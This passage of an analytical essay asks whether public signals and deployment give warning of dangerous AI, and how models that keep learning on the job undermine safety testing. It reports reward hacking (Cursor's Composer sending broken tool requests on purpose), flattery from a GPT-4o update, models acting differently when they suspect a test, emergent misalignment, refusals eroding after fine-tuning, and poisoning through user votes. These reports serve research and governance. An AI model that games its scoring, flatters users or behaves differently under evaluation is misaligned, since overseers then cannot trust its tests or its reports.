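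METR's study of Anthropic provides a partial check, estimating a 1.9-fold speed-up from an index of benchmark scores. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives METR's wider range as 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those polls as very weak evidence.

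Anthropic could also decide which of METR's reasons the public saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. His defence is reasonable, but it would apply to nearly every early sign of an intelligence explosion, because the case for hiding evidence gets stronger the more it reveals about how AI is accelerating.

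Even a defensible summary can mislead. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement would have given readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to a factor of 2.

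OpenAI has tried a different measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that nobody could have known beforehand that they would. A fall in perplexity therefore suggests that new abilities may be coming, but not which ones. A flat score can also be falsely reassuring. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

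### Records of use

The most informative sign would be a record of what people get AI to do. A developer that keeps such records could see whether users had begun asking for help with a dangerous step in virology, whether the answers were good, and whether the next version answered better. It could see a skill improving through use months before any economist could.

Outsiders get samples of this when developers release them. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by work task. The sample in the January 2026 edition included more than 3,000 tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index to separate jobs where AI replaces human effort from jobs where it assists, so their independent study of employment relies on data that one developer collects, classifies and releases on its own schedule. Anthropic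 has also let outside researchers, including METR, study Claude's use through Anthropic's own platform, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull.

Public traces are a poor measure of how much AI is used. Amplifying (2026), a little-known research group, counts the marks that coding agents leave on GitHub, where programmers share code. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant largely for use in companies' private code stores, which the public can't see. Cursor's editor signed almost none of its work before February 2026, then signed roughly a million changes a month that spring. Much of that increase came from the change in labelling, so counting signatures would have overstated the growth in use.

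The companies' internal records are very detailed. Anthropic says that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any moment on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. The public knows that total but not what the blocked agents were trying to do. An attempt to delete a temporary folder would count the same as an attempt to copy a model's weights out of the company.

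### Four months inside the company

Anthropic used Mythos in-house for four months in 2026 before releasing it. During that time, customers couldn't complain about it and economists couldn't detect it. In the earlier example with 24 months of warning, the law took effect with three months to spare. If the first credible sign had appeared four months later, when customers got the model, the law would have been a month late.

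When progress is faster, a hidden interval of the same length conceals more of it. At METR's central estimate, four months at Anthropic now contain about as much progress as seven and a half months did before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models that METR examined, whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic's public estimate, though late and somewhat low, already showed a speedup of about 1.7 times. Adding the newer models raised the estimate to about 1.9, a change well within the margin of error. The forecaster Peter Wildeford's view, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the acceleration shows only when one counts the internal models is therefore a little too strong.

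In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicts that the interval will shrink, because laboratories that wait to release their smartest model give up what they would learn from deployment. Earlier release would help outsiders, since a model in public use leaves all the signs described above. But the developer and its invited testers use the same four months to look for dangerous abilities, and a laboratory that released after three weeks would know less about what its model can do. METR says a time-horizon evaluation alone typically takes at least one to two weeks.

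The pressure to release would probably be weakest for AI research and programming, the skills that could contribute to an intelligence explosion, because a model gets plenty of practice at them through in-house use. A company could also release a model to a few trusted customers and collect much of the data it wants without letting the public see anything.

### Would a learning AI wake people up first?

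Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI forecasting, suggests that continual learning might alert the world to powerful AI before it makes AI much more dangerous. He argues that pretraining gives models broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives them deep ability in narrow skills that developers pick by hand. The first version of continual learning might only help a model adapt to a particular job at the shallow level. That would be worth a lot of money and displace workers visibly enough to get politicians' attention. But Nesov thinks the risk of catastrophe wouldn't rise much unless AI could also train itself deeply in any skill it chose. He limits this claim to the next few years and expects more computing power to open other routes around 2029 to 2031.

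One critic replied that a system that remembers its work could handle much longer projects, which seems dangerous in itself. Nesov answered that long projects still need deep skill, and that existing methods would keep producing that skill one narrow field at a time. Another critic doubted that the public would notice this advance in particular, since people who already think AI learns from every chat won't be startled when it starts to. He described a professor who, in February 2024, offered students extra credit for correcting ChatGPT whenever it named somebody else as the leading expert in his field. The professor believed the corrections were already teaching the model. Others thought a system that visibly learns would frighten people because it would feel more like a person.

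Nesov's suggestion depends on a long gap between weak and strong continual learning. Patel's guess that a human-level version might take another five to ten years after the first products appeared gives some support for such a gap. But the alarm Nesov describes would be about jobs, and the employment data show how slowly and ambiguously that alarm can build. Some danger has also arrived before it, since OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity before any laboratory was known to have released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use. Astra doesn't refute Nesov, who was writing about the loss of human control or extinction, but anyone waiting for visible job losses before worrying about cyber attacks would already be late.

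### Who sees what, and when

The delays in this table are rough judgements that assume developers keep publishing about as much as they did in late 2026.

| Sign | Who can see it | How late it comes | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | Investors, then the public | Months after a useful model goes on sale | Customers find AI worth paying for |
| Adoption surveys | Anyone | Months | People use AI, perhaps for very little |
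| Fewer junior hires, job losses | Economists with payroll data | Years, with the cause still in dispute | AI may be replacing some routine office work |
| Complaints | Customers and the developer | Days, if the customer notices the fault | The system fails at ordinary tasks |
| Incidents | Victims first, then the public | After the harm | A system had a dangerous ability in at least one setting |
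| METR's time horizons | Anyone, up to about 16 hours | Weeks or months after public release | Skill at well-defined software, research and cyber tasks |
| Anthropic's research automation index | The company, then the public | Weeks or more, on the company's schedule | The company relies on AI to build AI |
| Perplexity of new models | The developer, then the public if it publishes | Whenever the developer chooses | Better pretraining, with no indication of which skills follow |
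| Records of use | The developer and researchers it invites | Almost at once for the developer, months for others | What people get AI to do, including attempts at misuse |
| Danger tests on unreleased models | The developer and testers it invites | At once for them, often not before release for others | Whether the system can do the dangerous thing tested |

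## Whether learning on the job could raise ability suddenly

Revenue figures, payroll data and test results arrive weeks or months apart, so they give a usable warning only if AI doesn't improve much between readings. Premise 4 assumes this, because it holds that ability rises in small steps. One objection is that if AI learns mainly by doing real work, its ability could rise fastest just after millions of copies start learning at work, and in thousands of occupations at once. This objection starts from the same idea that makes deployment reassuring.

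### One system that learns every job

The "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" comes from Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things over time, which the models couldn't do. He therefore expected AI to change office work more slowly than some of his guests predicted, but he expected its value to jump once models could learn on the job.

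In Patel's account, a developer releases a system that learns from experience the way a person does. Firms use copies of it in different jobs, and each copy gets better at its own. The developer then combines what the copies learned into one system that can do all of those jobs. People can't pool their experience this way. Patel concluded that such a system might quickly become a superintelligence in practice without any new algorithms. Unlike a software intelligence explosion, this process would depend on the work the system does for customers.

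In December 2025 Patel described the idea in more detail, crediting the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do different jobs, each with a general core of ability and whatever else its job requires. They would send what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would train on those lessons in batches.

### A million copies for a month

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a million copies of its system working 24 hours a day. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the copies together gain about 12,000 working years of experience a day, or 360,000 in a month. Most of it repeats what the system already knows, but if 1% is new and usable, a monthly update would add about 3,600 years of experience. Spread evenly over 5,000 occupations, that is almost nine months of experience in each, so the system would gain experience in every occupation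 nearly nine times as fast as a person gains it in one.

The 1% estimate matters most because nobody has measured the usable share, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A developer can count its copies and their hours, and an error of a factor of two in either changes the answer by the same factor.

| Share of experience that is new and usable | Working years in a monthly update | Experience per occupation, each month |
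|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36,000 | 7 years |
| 1% | 3,600 | 9 months |
| 0.1% | 360 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 0.001% | 3.6 | 1.4 hours |

The arithmetic also assumes that the system learns as much from an hour of useful experience as a person would. If it needed 100,000 times as much experience, which is the low end of Forethought's comparison between language models and human readers, it would learn from the 3,600 years what a person learns in 72 working hours. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because pretraining starts from random weights while a deployed model has already learned a great deal. But Patel's scenario needs a system that learns nearly as efficiently as a person, and with today's methods the same million copies would add much less.

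### The millionth consultant

Patel expects diminishing returns from adding more copies. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would learn anything important that the others had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law, in which N copies learn N^a times as much as one copy and a is less than 1. If a were 0.5, a million consultants would learn only a thousand times as much as one.

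The copies would learn more in total if they did different jobs. A million copies spread over 5,000 occupations make 200 per occupation. With the same exponent, each group would learn about 14 times as much as a single copy, and all the groups together would learn about 70,000 times as much. That is about 70 times as much as if every copy went into consulting. The real advantage would be smaller, because occupations overlap and a payroll clerk meets many of the same problems as a bookkeeper. Still, diminishing returns limit how expert AI becomes at one job much more than how many jobs it can learn. They also make learning fastest at the start of deployment, when each copy is still seeing new things. That is a bad time for rapid change, because customers and regulators would know the system least well.

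### Turning experience into lessons

A record of work doesn't teach a model much until something converts it into useful training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), demonstrated this with short factual passages. A model with about seven billion weights had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It got 32.7% right without any training on the passages and 33.5% after training directly on the text. When it first wrote out what followed from the passage and then trained on its own notes, it got 39.7%.

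The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the note-writing. The model drafted several sets of notes, a program trained a separate copy of the model on each set, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the sets whose copies answered best. After two rounds the score was 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% that the same model reached with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The score fell to 43.8% when the model learned 200 passages at once, and when it learned passages one after another, its scores on earlier ones gradually declined. The experiment is small, and each passage came with questions and correct answers, which most work doesn't provide.

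Real work provides messier feedback, and Cursor has published the most about how it uses this feedback. Cursor reports that Tab, its model that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions people accept. Cursor now does something similar with Composer, which carries out larger coding tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it, in a cycle that takes about five hours.

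This is already pooled learning, since thousands of programmers' reactions go into one shared model. The gains so far are modest. In a trial that split users between the old and new versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy, so progress shows only with large batches. Cursor attributes Composer 2.5's substantial improvement over its predecessor to larger-scale training, harder practice environments and new learning methods, which are mostly laboratory work.

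The model also found ways to cheat. Cursor originally threw out any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to send broken requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example couldn't lower its score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies that contained edits fell steeply until engineers changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because frustrated users notice. That is probably true of code that doesn't run, but a tile importer might not notice for months that its AI bookkeeper had started sending every difficult entry to the controller.

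OpenAI had a more public failure with feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began restoring the old one within days. In May it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The new version had done well in automated tests, and people in a small trial had liked it, though some expert testers had said that something felt off. OpenAI's engineers made this update deliberately, so it wasn't continual learning, but it showed that feedback from use can abruptly change a general-purpose model for hundreds of millions of people. The update changed the model's manner, and nobody reported a jump in its ability.

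Both companies had signals that arrive within seconds or hours. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Patel that current AI judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each example. He sees both as matters of degree, and both are improving. If he is right, the usable share of experience could rise steadily without any breakthrough. Any surge would probably still come first in jobs with quick results, such as coding, sales and customer service.

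### Keeping old skills

A model that learns a new job by overwriting old ones gains little overall. Catastrophic forgetting has therefore looked like a natural brake on learning from deployment, but research in 2026 suggests that it may be a weak one. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used a simple remedy called replay. Before training on new material, they had the model generate text resembling what it had originally learned from. During training they minimised

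total loss = loss on new material + λ × change in the model's predictions on the replayed text,

where λ sets how strongly the training protects old behaviour. In a toy test, a model with two million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and a second kind of arithmetic in turn. With ordinary training its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed, and with replay it lost nothing. The researchers then taught a one-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open model family, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Replay almost entirely prevented losses on science and general knowledge questions.

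Replay failed when the model had little capacity left. Language models seem to store about two to four bits of information per weight. A six-million-weight model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English. Developers often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run, so the models with the most copies at work could be the ones least able to learn more. A developer can get around this by retraining a larger model, but that takes months, and improvements would then arrive in occasional big releases instead of steadily.

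Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. Transformer mentioned some evidence that larger language models forget more. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less when they start from the same level of performance. Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, weaken any weight change that conflicts with the model's earlier behaviour, and they found that this worked better in larger models. The two newer studies are better evidence, but most of their models were far smaller than commercial ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so his confidence should be discounted somewhat.

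If replay works at full scale, its main drawback is the extra computing, because most of the experiments matched every batch of new material with a batch of replayed text. Developers would still have to check each update for lost skills. This is difficult because an average score can hide losses in particular skills, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports. These checks would smooth progress somewhat by keeping developers from releasing every update as soon as it finished training.

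### Combining what separate copies learned

Patel's scenario also requires a way to combine what different copies learn. If each customer's copy trains its own adapter (the small set of added weights used in low-rank adaptation), the developer has thousands of separately trained adapters. Adding them together can push the model in conflicting directions.

In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), researchers merged just four adapters into a Llama model with eight billion weights. The simplest method cut its score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3%. Better methods kept the score near 70.7%, one of them by halving the strength of the changes. With a defective adapter included, the simplest method's loss roughly doubled to 21.7 points, which suggests that one badly trained customer copy could damage the shared model. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tested adapters that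 each stored documents needed to answer a question. Answers got worse with each adapter added, from one up to five, even though the merged adapters held everything required. In *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026), five adapters trained separately and then merged did worse than one trained on all five fields together.

Merging thousands of adapters may be much harder than merging five, and nobody has shown that it works. But a developer that can get its customers' records doesn't have to merge weights. It can train one model on all the records, as Cursor does. Merging is essential mainly when customers keep their records in-house, as many firms insist on doing. The obstacle to pooling is therefore partly commercial. Developers could overcome this obstacle without a technical advance if they offered their best models only to firms that shared their records, which Patel thinks they might do.

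### The cost of learning and of separate weights

Greenblatt also pointed out that efficient learning might use a lot of computing power. He estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations and expected training runs to use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as much per calculation as a person, today's computers would be enough to produce vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. He inferred that AI would either learn less from each example than a person or use more computing on it.

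In the invented example of a million copies, 3,600 working years is 90 careers of 40 years each. By his figures, if learning from a career takes as much computation as a human lifetime, the monthly update takes about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 3% of one of Greenblatt's training runs. But nobody knows in advance which 1% of the records is useful, and processing all 360,000 years at the same rate would take as much computation as nearly three such runs every month. Until a developer could pick out the useful hours with little computation, learning would be a good deal slower.

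Giving each customer its own weights is also expensive, because chips run efficiently when many requests use the same weights at once. In his later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that a large model works best when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time, and that a single user with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing per answer. A bank with thousands of employees could keep a private model busy, but a small firm such as a tile importer would have to use adapters or share one model with everybody else. High serving costs therefore make it harder for AI to learn the habits of one small firm, but they also push developers towards a single shared model, in which case ability would rise everywhere together.

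### What AI companies had released by late 2026

In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it in a satisfying way in 2026, according to Transformer. With a month of 2026 left, no public product clearly matched that prediction. Providers still update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

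The largest companies have mostly released agents that keep working and retain information. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots, announced in September 2026, which have their own cloud computers, connect to more than 4,000 applications and keep context between sessions. Meta's Muse agent remembers details about its user, and Google's Gemini Spark keeps working when a phone is off. Like the AI bookkeeper's notes about Harlow, this stored information can make an agent much more useful to one person without changing the shared model.

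In 2025, a reader who had worked on the problem for almost three years replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that this approach could go much further if an agent's whole career were treated as one session, letting it learn from everything it had seen. He estimated that a software engineer's career would need a context window about a million times longer than those available then. Long windows are also expensive, and extra examples soon stop helping. Solving these problems would let agents learn on the job with frozen weights, but combining the experience of a million careers would still be a separate problem.

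Smaller companies do retrain weights. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up valued at $300 million, connects to a customer's work applications, collects feedback on a model's performance and automatically uses it to retrain an open model. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models contract analysis and business valuation, fields where Reed expects good records to be scarce. The founders say they keep humans in control of training. But each client improves only its own model.

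Google's research changes the design of the model itself. Its Titans system adds a small memory module that updates its weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Another design, Nested Learning, updates some weights more often than others. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes models forget a little less. The model Google used to demonstrate it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google's tests didn't measure whether the model could learn new skills in real settings.

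### Smooth curves and sudden usefulness

Learning of this kind could be continuous and still be fast. In the invented example, a developer could release a monthly update carrying 3,600 years of experience or a more gradual-looking daily one carrying 120. Either way, the system would gain about 43,000 working years in a year. A regulator who compared each version with the previous one might find nothing alarming all year, because each change was small.

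Ability and usefulness can also rise at different speeds. Suppose the AI bookkeeper makes 200 entries a month, and its owner will stop checking them only when most months contain no mistakes. If it gets 2% of entries wrong, it has about a 2% chance of a perfect month. At 0.5% the chance is 37%, and at 0.1% it is 82%. The error rate falls steadily, but the owner goes from checking everything to checking almost nothing within a few updates. Thousands of firms using the same model could reach that point together, and outsiders would see a sudden wave of automation even though ability had risen gradually. Patel's prediction of a "huge discontinuity" was about the value of the models. His claim about superintelligence is about ability, and the evidence for a leap in usefulness doesn't support it.

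Ability could also jump without any change in usefulness. Copies of a model might work in the computer departments of thousands of hospitals, banks and factories, where one learns that a certain brand of scanner never gets security updates and another learns which alarms night staff ignore. No customer would buy the combined knowledge, and each would see only its own part of it. Yet a model trained on what all the copies learned could become able to break into many kinds of organisation while the product looked the same to every customer. This hypothetical example is a reason to track what a model learns from pooled updates as well as how it performs at work.

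### How weak would the first version be?

Patel expects the public to see a broken early version of continual learning well before one that learns like a person, rather than a sudden announcement that somebody has solved it, because companies like to release new features quickly. He compares this with GPT-3, which showed that a model could learn from examples in its input but left years of improvements to make. In December 2025 he also expected rivals to copy the first working version soon, because earlier advantages such as chat data hadn't given any company a lasting lead. By August 2026 he thought the leader's advantage would grow once models learned from use, since the best model would attract the most work and feedback. The two views are consistent if early versions learn much less from use than later ones.

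Others think the early, weak period could be short. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suspected the limit would hold until somebody found a "magic trick", like using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step. Patel had noted that the first such model, OpenAI's o1, came two years after GPT-4. Mowshowitz replied that most of that time went into having the idea and committing to it, and that OpenAI built the model in about four months once it knew the idea worked.

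A recent experiment suggests that measured ability can jump even when little new knowledge is added. The Rio Times describes a November 2026 blog post in which Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit probably unlocked something the model had already learned, though the result comes from a single test. By contrast, in the preprint about a model that edited its own weights, the three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves.

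A stockpile of records could make the first strong version much better than Patel expects. He assumes that copies begin learning when the new feature arrives, but the developer could have saved records for years before then. In the invented example, a million copies would produce records of about 4.4 million working years in one year. If 1% were useful and a new method could learn from them, the first update could draw on 44,000 years of experience, or nearly nine years in each of 5,000 occupations. The jump would probably be smaller in practice, because many contracts forbid a developer to keep customers' records, many records don't show whether the work turned out well, and processing all the records at Greenblatt's rate would take more than 30 of his training runs. A developer that stored outcomes carefully would come closest to a sudden rise in ability.

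Kokotajlo agrees that learning on the job would arrive in stages but disagrees about how long they would last. In AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote, developers start with weekly updates, move to daily ones and add more and more data from real jobs. A clumsy method in early 2027 gives way to an elegant one by the middle of the year. In a June 2025 reply to Patel, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a person by the end of 2028, while Patel gave even odds for 2032. Kokotajlo expected AI to be automating AI research by then, so advances that normally take years would arrive within months.

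The first half of premise 4 is therefore likely to hold at the start. The evidence from Cursor and from research on merging points to small gains, and a weak first product would be a credible warning. The amount of warning would depend on how quickly a strong version followed. If Patel is right that human-level learning takes another five to ten years after the first products, the legislature in the illustrative case would have ample time to pass its law, but if the stages take months, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the law would come too late.

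## Abilities and behaviour that change after testing

Premise 4 also holds that society can survive AI's early failures and learn from them. That is easiest with a frozen model. If the model fails at one bank, every other bank that uses it has the same weights and can expect the same failure, and the developer can fix them all with one update. Safety test results also apply to every copy in use, because each is identical to the tested copy. A system that learns on the job is subject to drift, a change in its abilities or behaviour after testing. The test results then describe an earlier version of the system, and people may learn little from a failure at one bank about the system at the next.

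### Three ways for a tested model to change

A developer might update one shared model every day for all its customers, much as Cursor already does for programmers, or keep separate weights for each customer. In a Mint column, a technology lawyer imagines a law firm whose model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes. The same model could become exceptionally good at finding loopholes for criminals, and a hospital's model could learn which treatments kill without leaving a trace. Someone might also download a small open model and train it further without involving the developer.

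| Form of change | What there is to test | Who could test it | What one failure tells other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, updated daily | A new version every day | The developer, or a regulator with access | A great deal, since they have the same model |
| Separate weights per customer | One changing version per customer | The developer that hosts them | Something, if their work is similar |
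| Model retrained by its owner | An unknown number of versions | The owner | Very little, and they may never hear of it |

A bad update to a shared model reaches every user at once, but the developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. If each customer has separate weights, a bad change harms one customer at a time. Society survives such failures more easily but learns less from them. When an owner runs a private copy, the harm is also local, but no developer can reverse the change.

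Behaviour can also change while the weights stay frozen, as it did when the AI bookkeeper kept notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave two models an external memory that turned the outcome of each task, or a user's correction, into written rules. The models' success rates rose as the memory filled but stayed level without it. Testing the weights alone would miss that improvement.

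### CodeBot after six months

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a fictional coding assistant, CodeBot, which adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default.

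Over the next six months CodeBot works with security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss flaws, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users, mostly developers with honest purposes, complain when it refuses a request, so training for user satisfaction teaches it to refuse less often. It may also come to recognise the formal wording and systematic probing typical of safety tests, and behave more cautiously when it meets them. A second test would then show CodeBot behaving more cautiously than it does with customers.

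No large developer has released a model that keeps learning from use, so these concerns rest on reasoning about a hypothetical product. The evidence is weakest for ability drift. Cursor's gains from live use were small, and nobody has publicly reported a deployed model that picked up a dangerous skill from its users. The evidence that refusals erode is stronger, but it comes from experiments in which researchers retrained a model once on a fixed set of data. Some frozen models already recognise tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during a test that it suspected it was being tested. It is unknown whether learning from use would make this more common. Frequent retesting could do so if the model also learned from the tests, but evaluators can avoid that by testing a copy with its learning switched off.

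### Bad code and poisonous fish

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the retrained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misalignment was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards to show interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

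Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They counted a model as affected only if the insecure version came out significantly worse, which separates the effect from the damage that any retraining does. Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. That isn't reassuring about the leading models, which are probably at least as large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in all four models it covers, all of them large. The training material matters as well. Insecure code affected a Llama model with 70 billion weights in only one of two runs, but in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial data raised a similar model's rate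 of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%.

In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the problem entirely by stopping training early, once the model had learned at least 90% of the task. A developer can do this with a single training run because it chooses when the run ends. But a model that learns from its customers has no set end to its training, so it would keep learning from their careless or dishonest work long after it had mastered the job.

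Dubiński and colleagues tested training data that mixed good and bad examples, as most customers' work does. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In a second experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. The misaligned share stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the user asked for the answer in the form of code. Training on 10,000 further examples of good conduct didn't remove the problem for prompts that looked like code.

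These experiments are small and artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and a real firm's records would seldom be as bad as poisoned recipes. But the experiments suggest that retesting a deployed system with a standard list of questions could miss bad behaviour. The cues that triggered such behaviour came from the training data. In a deployed system, those data would be the customer's own work, which the tester would not have seen.

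### A hundred harmless examples

Retraining can also weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama with eight billion weights that complied with 6.2% of a set of harmful requests. After they trained all its weights on 100 ordinary examples of following instructions for five passes, it complied with 75.4%. The training was harsh enough to lower the model's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%, so a careful developer would probably have rejected the update anyway.

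Low-rank adaptation did much less damage at first. After 100 examples the model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests, fewer than before. After 5,000 examples it complied with 44.8%, while its knowledge score had fallen only from 69% to 65%. That result is more worrying than the collapse, because the model was still useful and its owner would have had little reason to look for a fault. The training setup also resembles what a developer would do if it gave each customer a small adapter and kept training it. A Qwen model with seven billion weights complied with only 9.1% of harmful requests after 5,000 examples. The study does not show how larger models would be affected.

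Guo and colleagues think the retrained model still recognises harmful requests, and that the damage is in its last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. When they copied the final layer's internal signals from the original model into the retrained one, they restored 96.9% of the original leaning towards refusal. Ten examples of proper refusals brought harmful compliance back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training. A developer could add such examples to every update. It should then test with prompts that resemble the customer's work, because in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, extra good examples hid some misbehaviour without removing it.

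Side effects also turn up in real products. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues cite a harmless case at OpenAI, where rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often.

### What one user's votes can do

CodeBot drifts without an attacker, but an attacker could steer a model that learns from ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The user gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and upvotes it whenever it appears. The researchers put 200 such votes among 2,000 pieces of feedback and trained a model with seven billion weights on them. In a two-way question, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before this training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending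 on how the attacker worded the prompts.

The attack still worked when the malicious votes were heavily diluted. With false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of false answers from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of malicious votes matters more than their proportion. If so, having more customers gives little protection. The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model repeated the false claim about the invented animal in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers at the usual dose of malicious votes. General ability hardly changed in any of the main tests, so a check that looked only for a drop in ability would have passed the compromised update.

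Commercial developers presumably filter feedback, but we can't tell from these experiments how well the filters work. The danger would be greatest for a shared model, because one user's votes could affect everyone. Giving each user separate weights would limit the damage to the attacker's own copy, but developers would have many more copies to test.

### Rules that look at a model once

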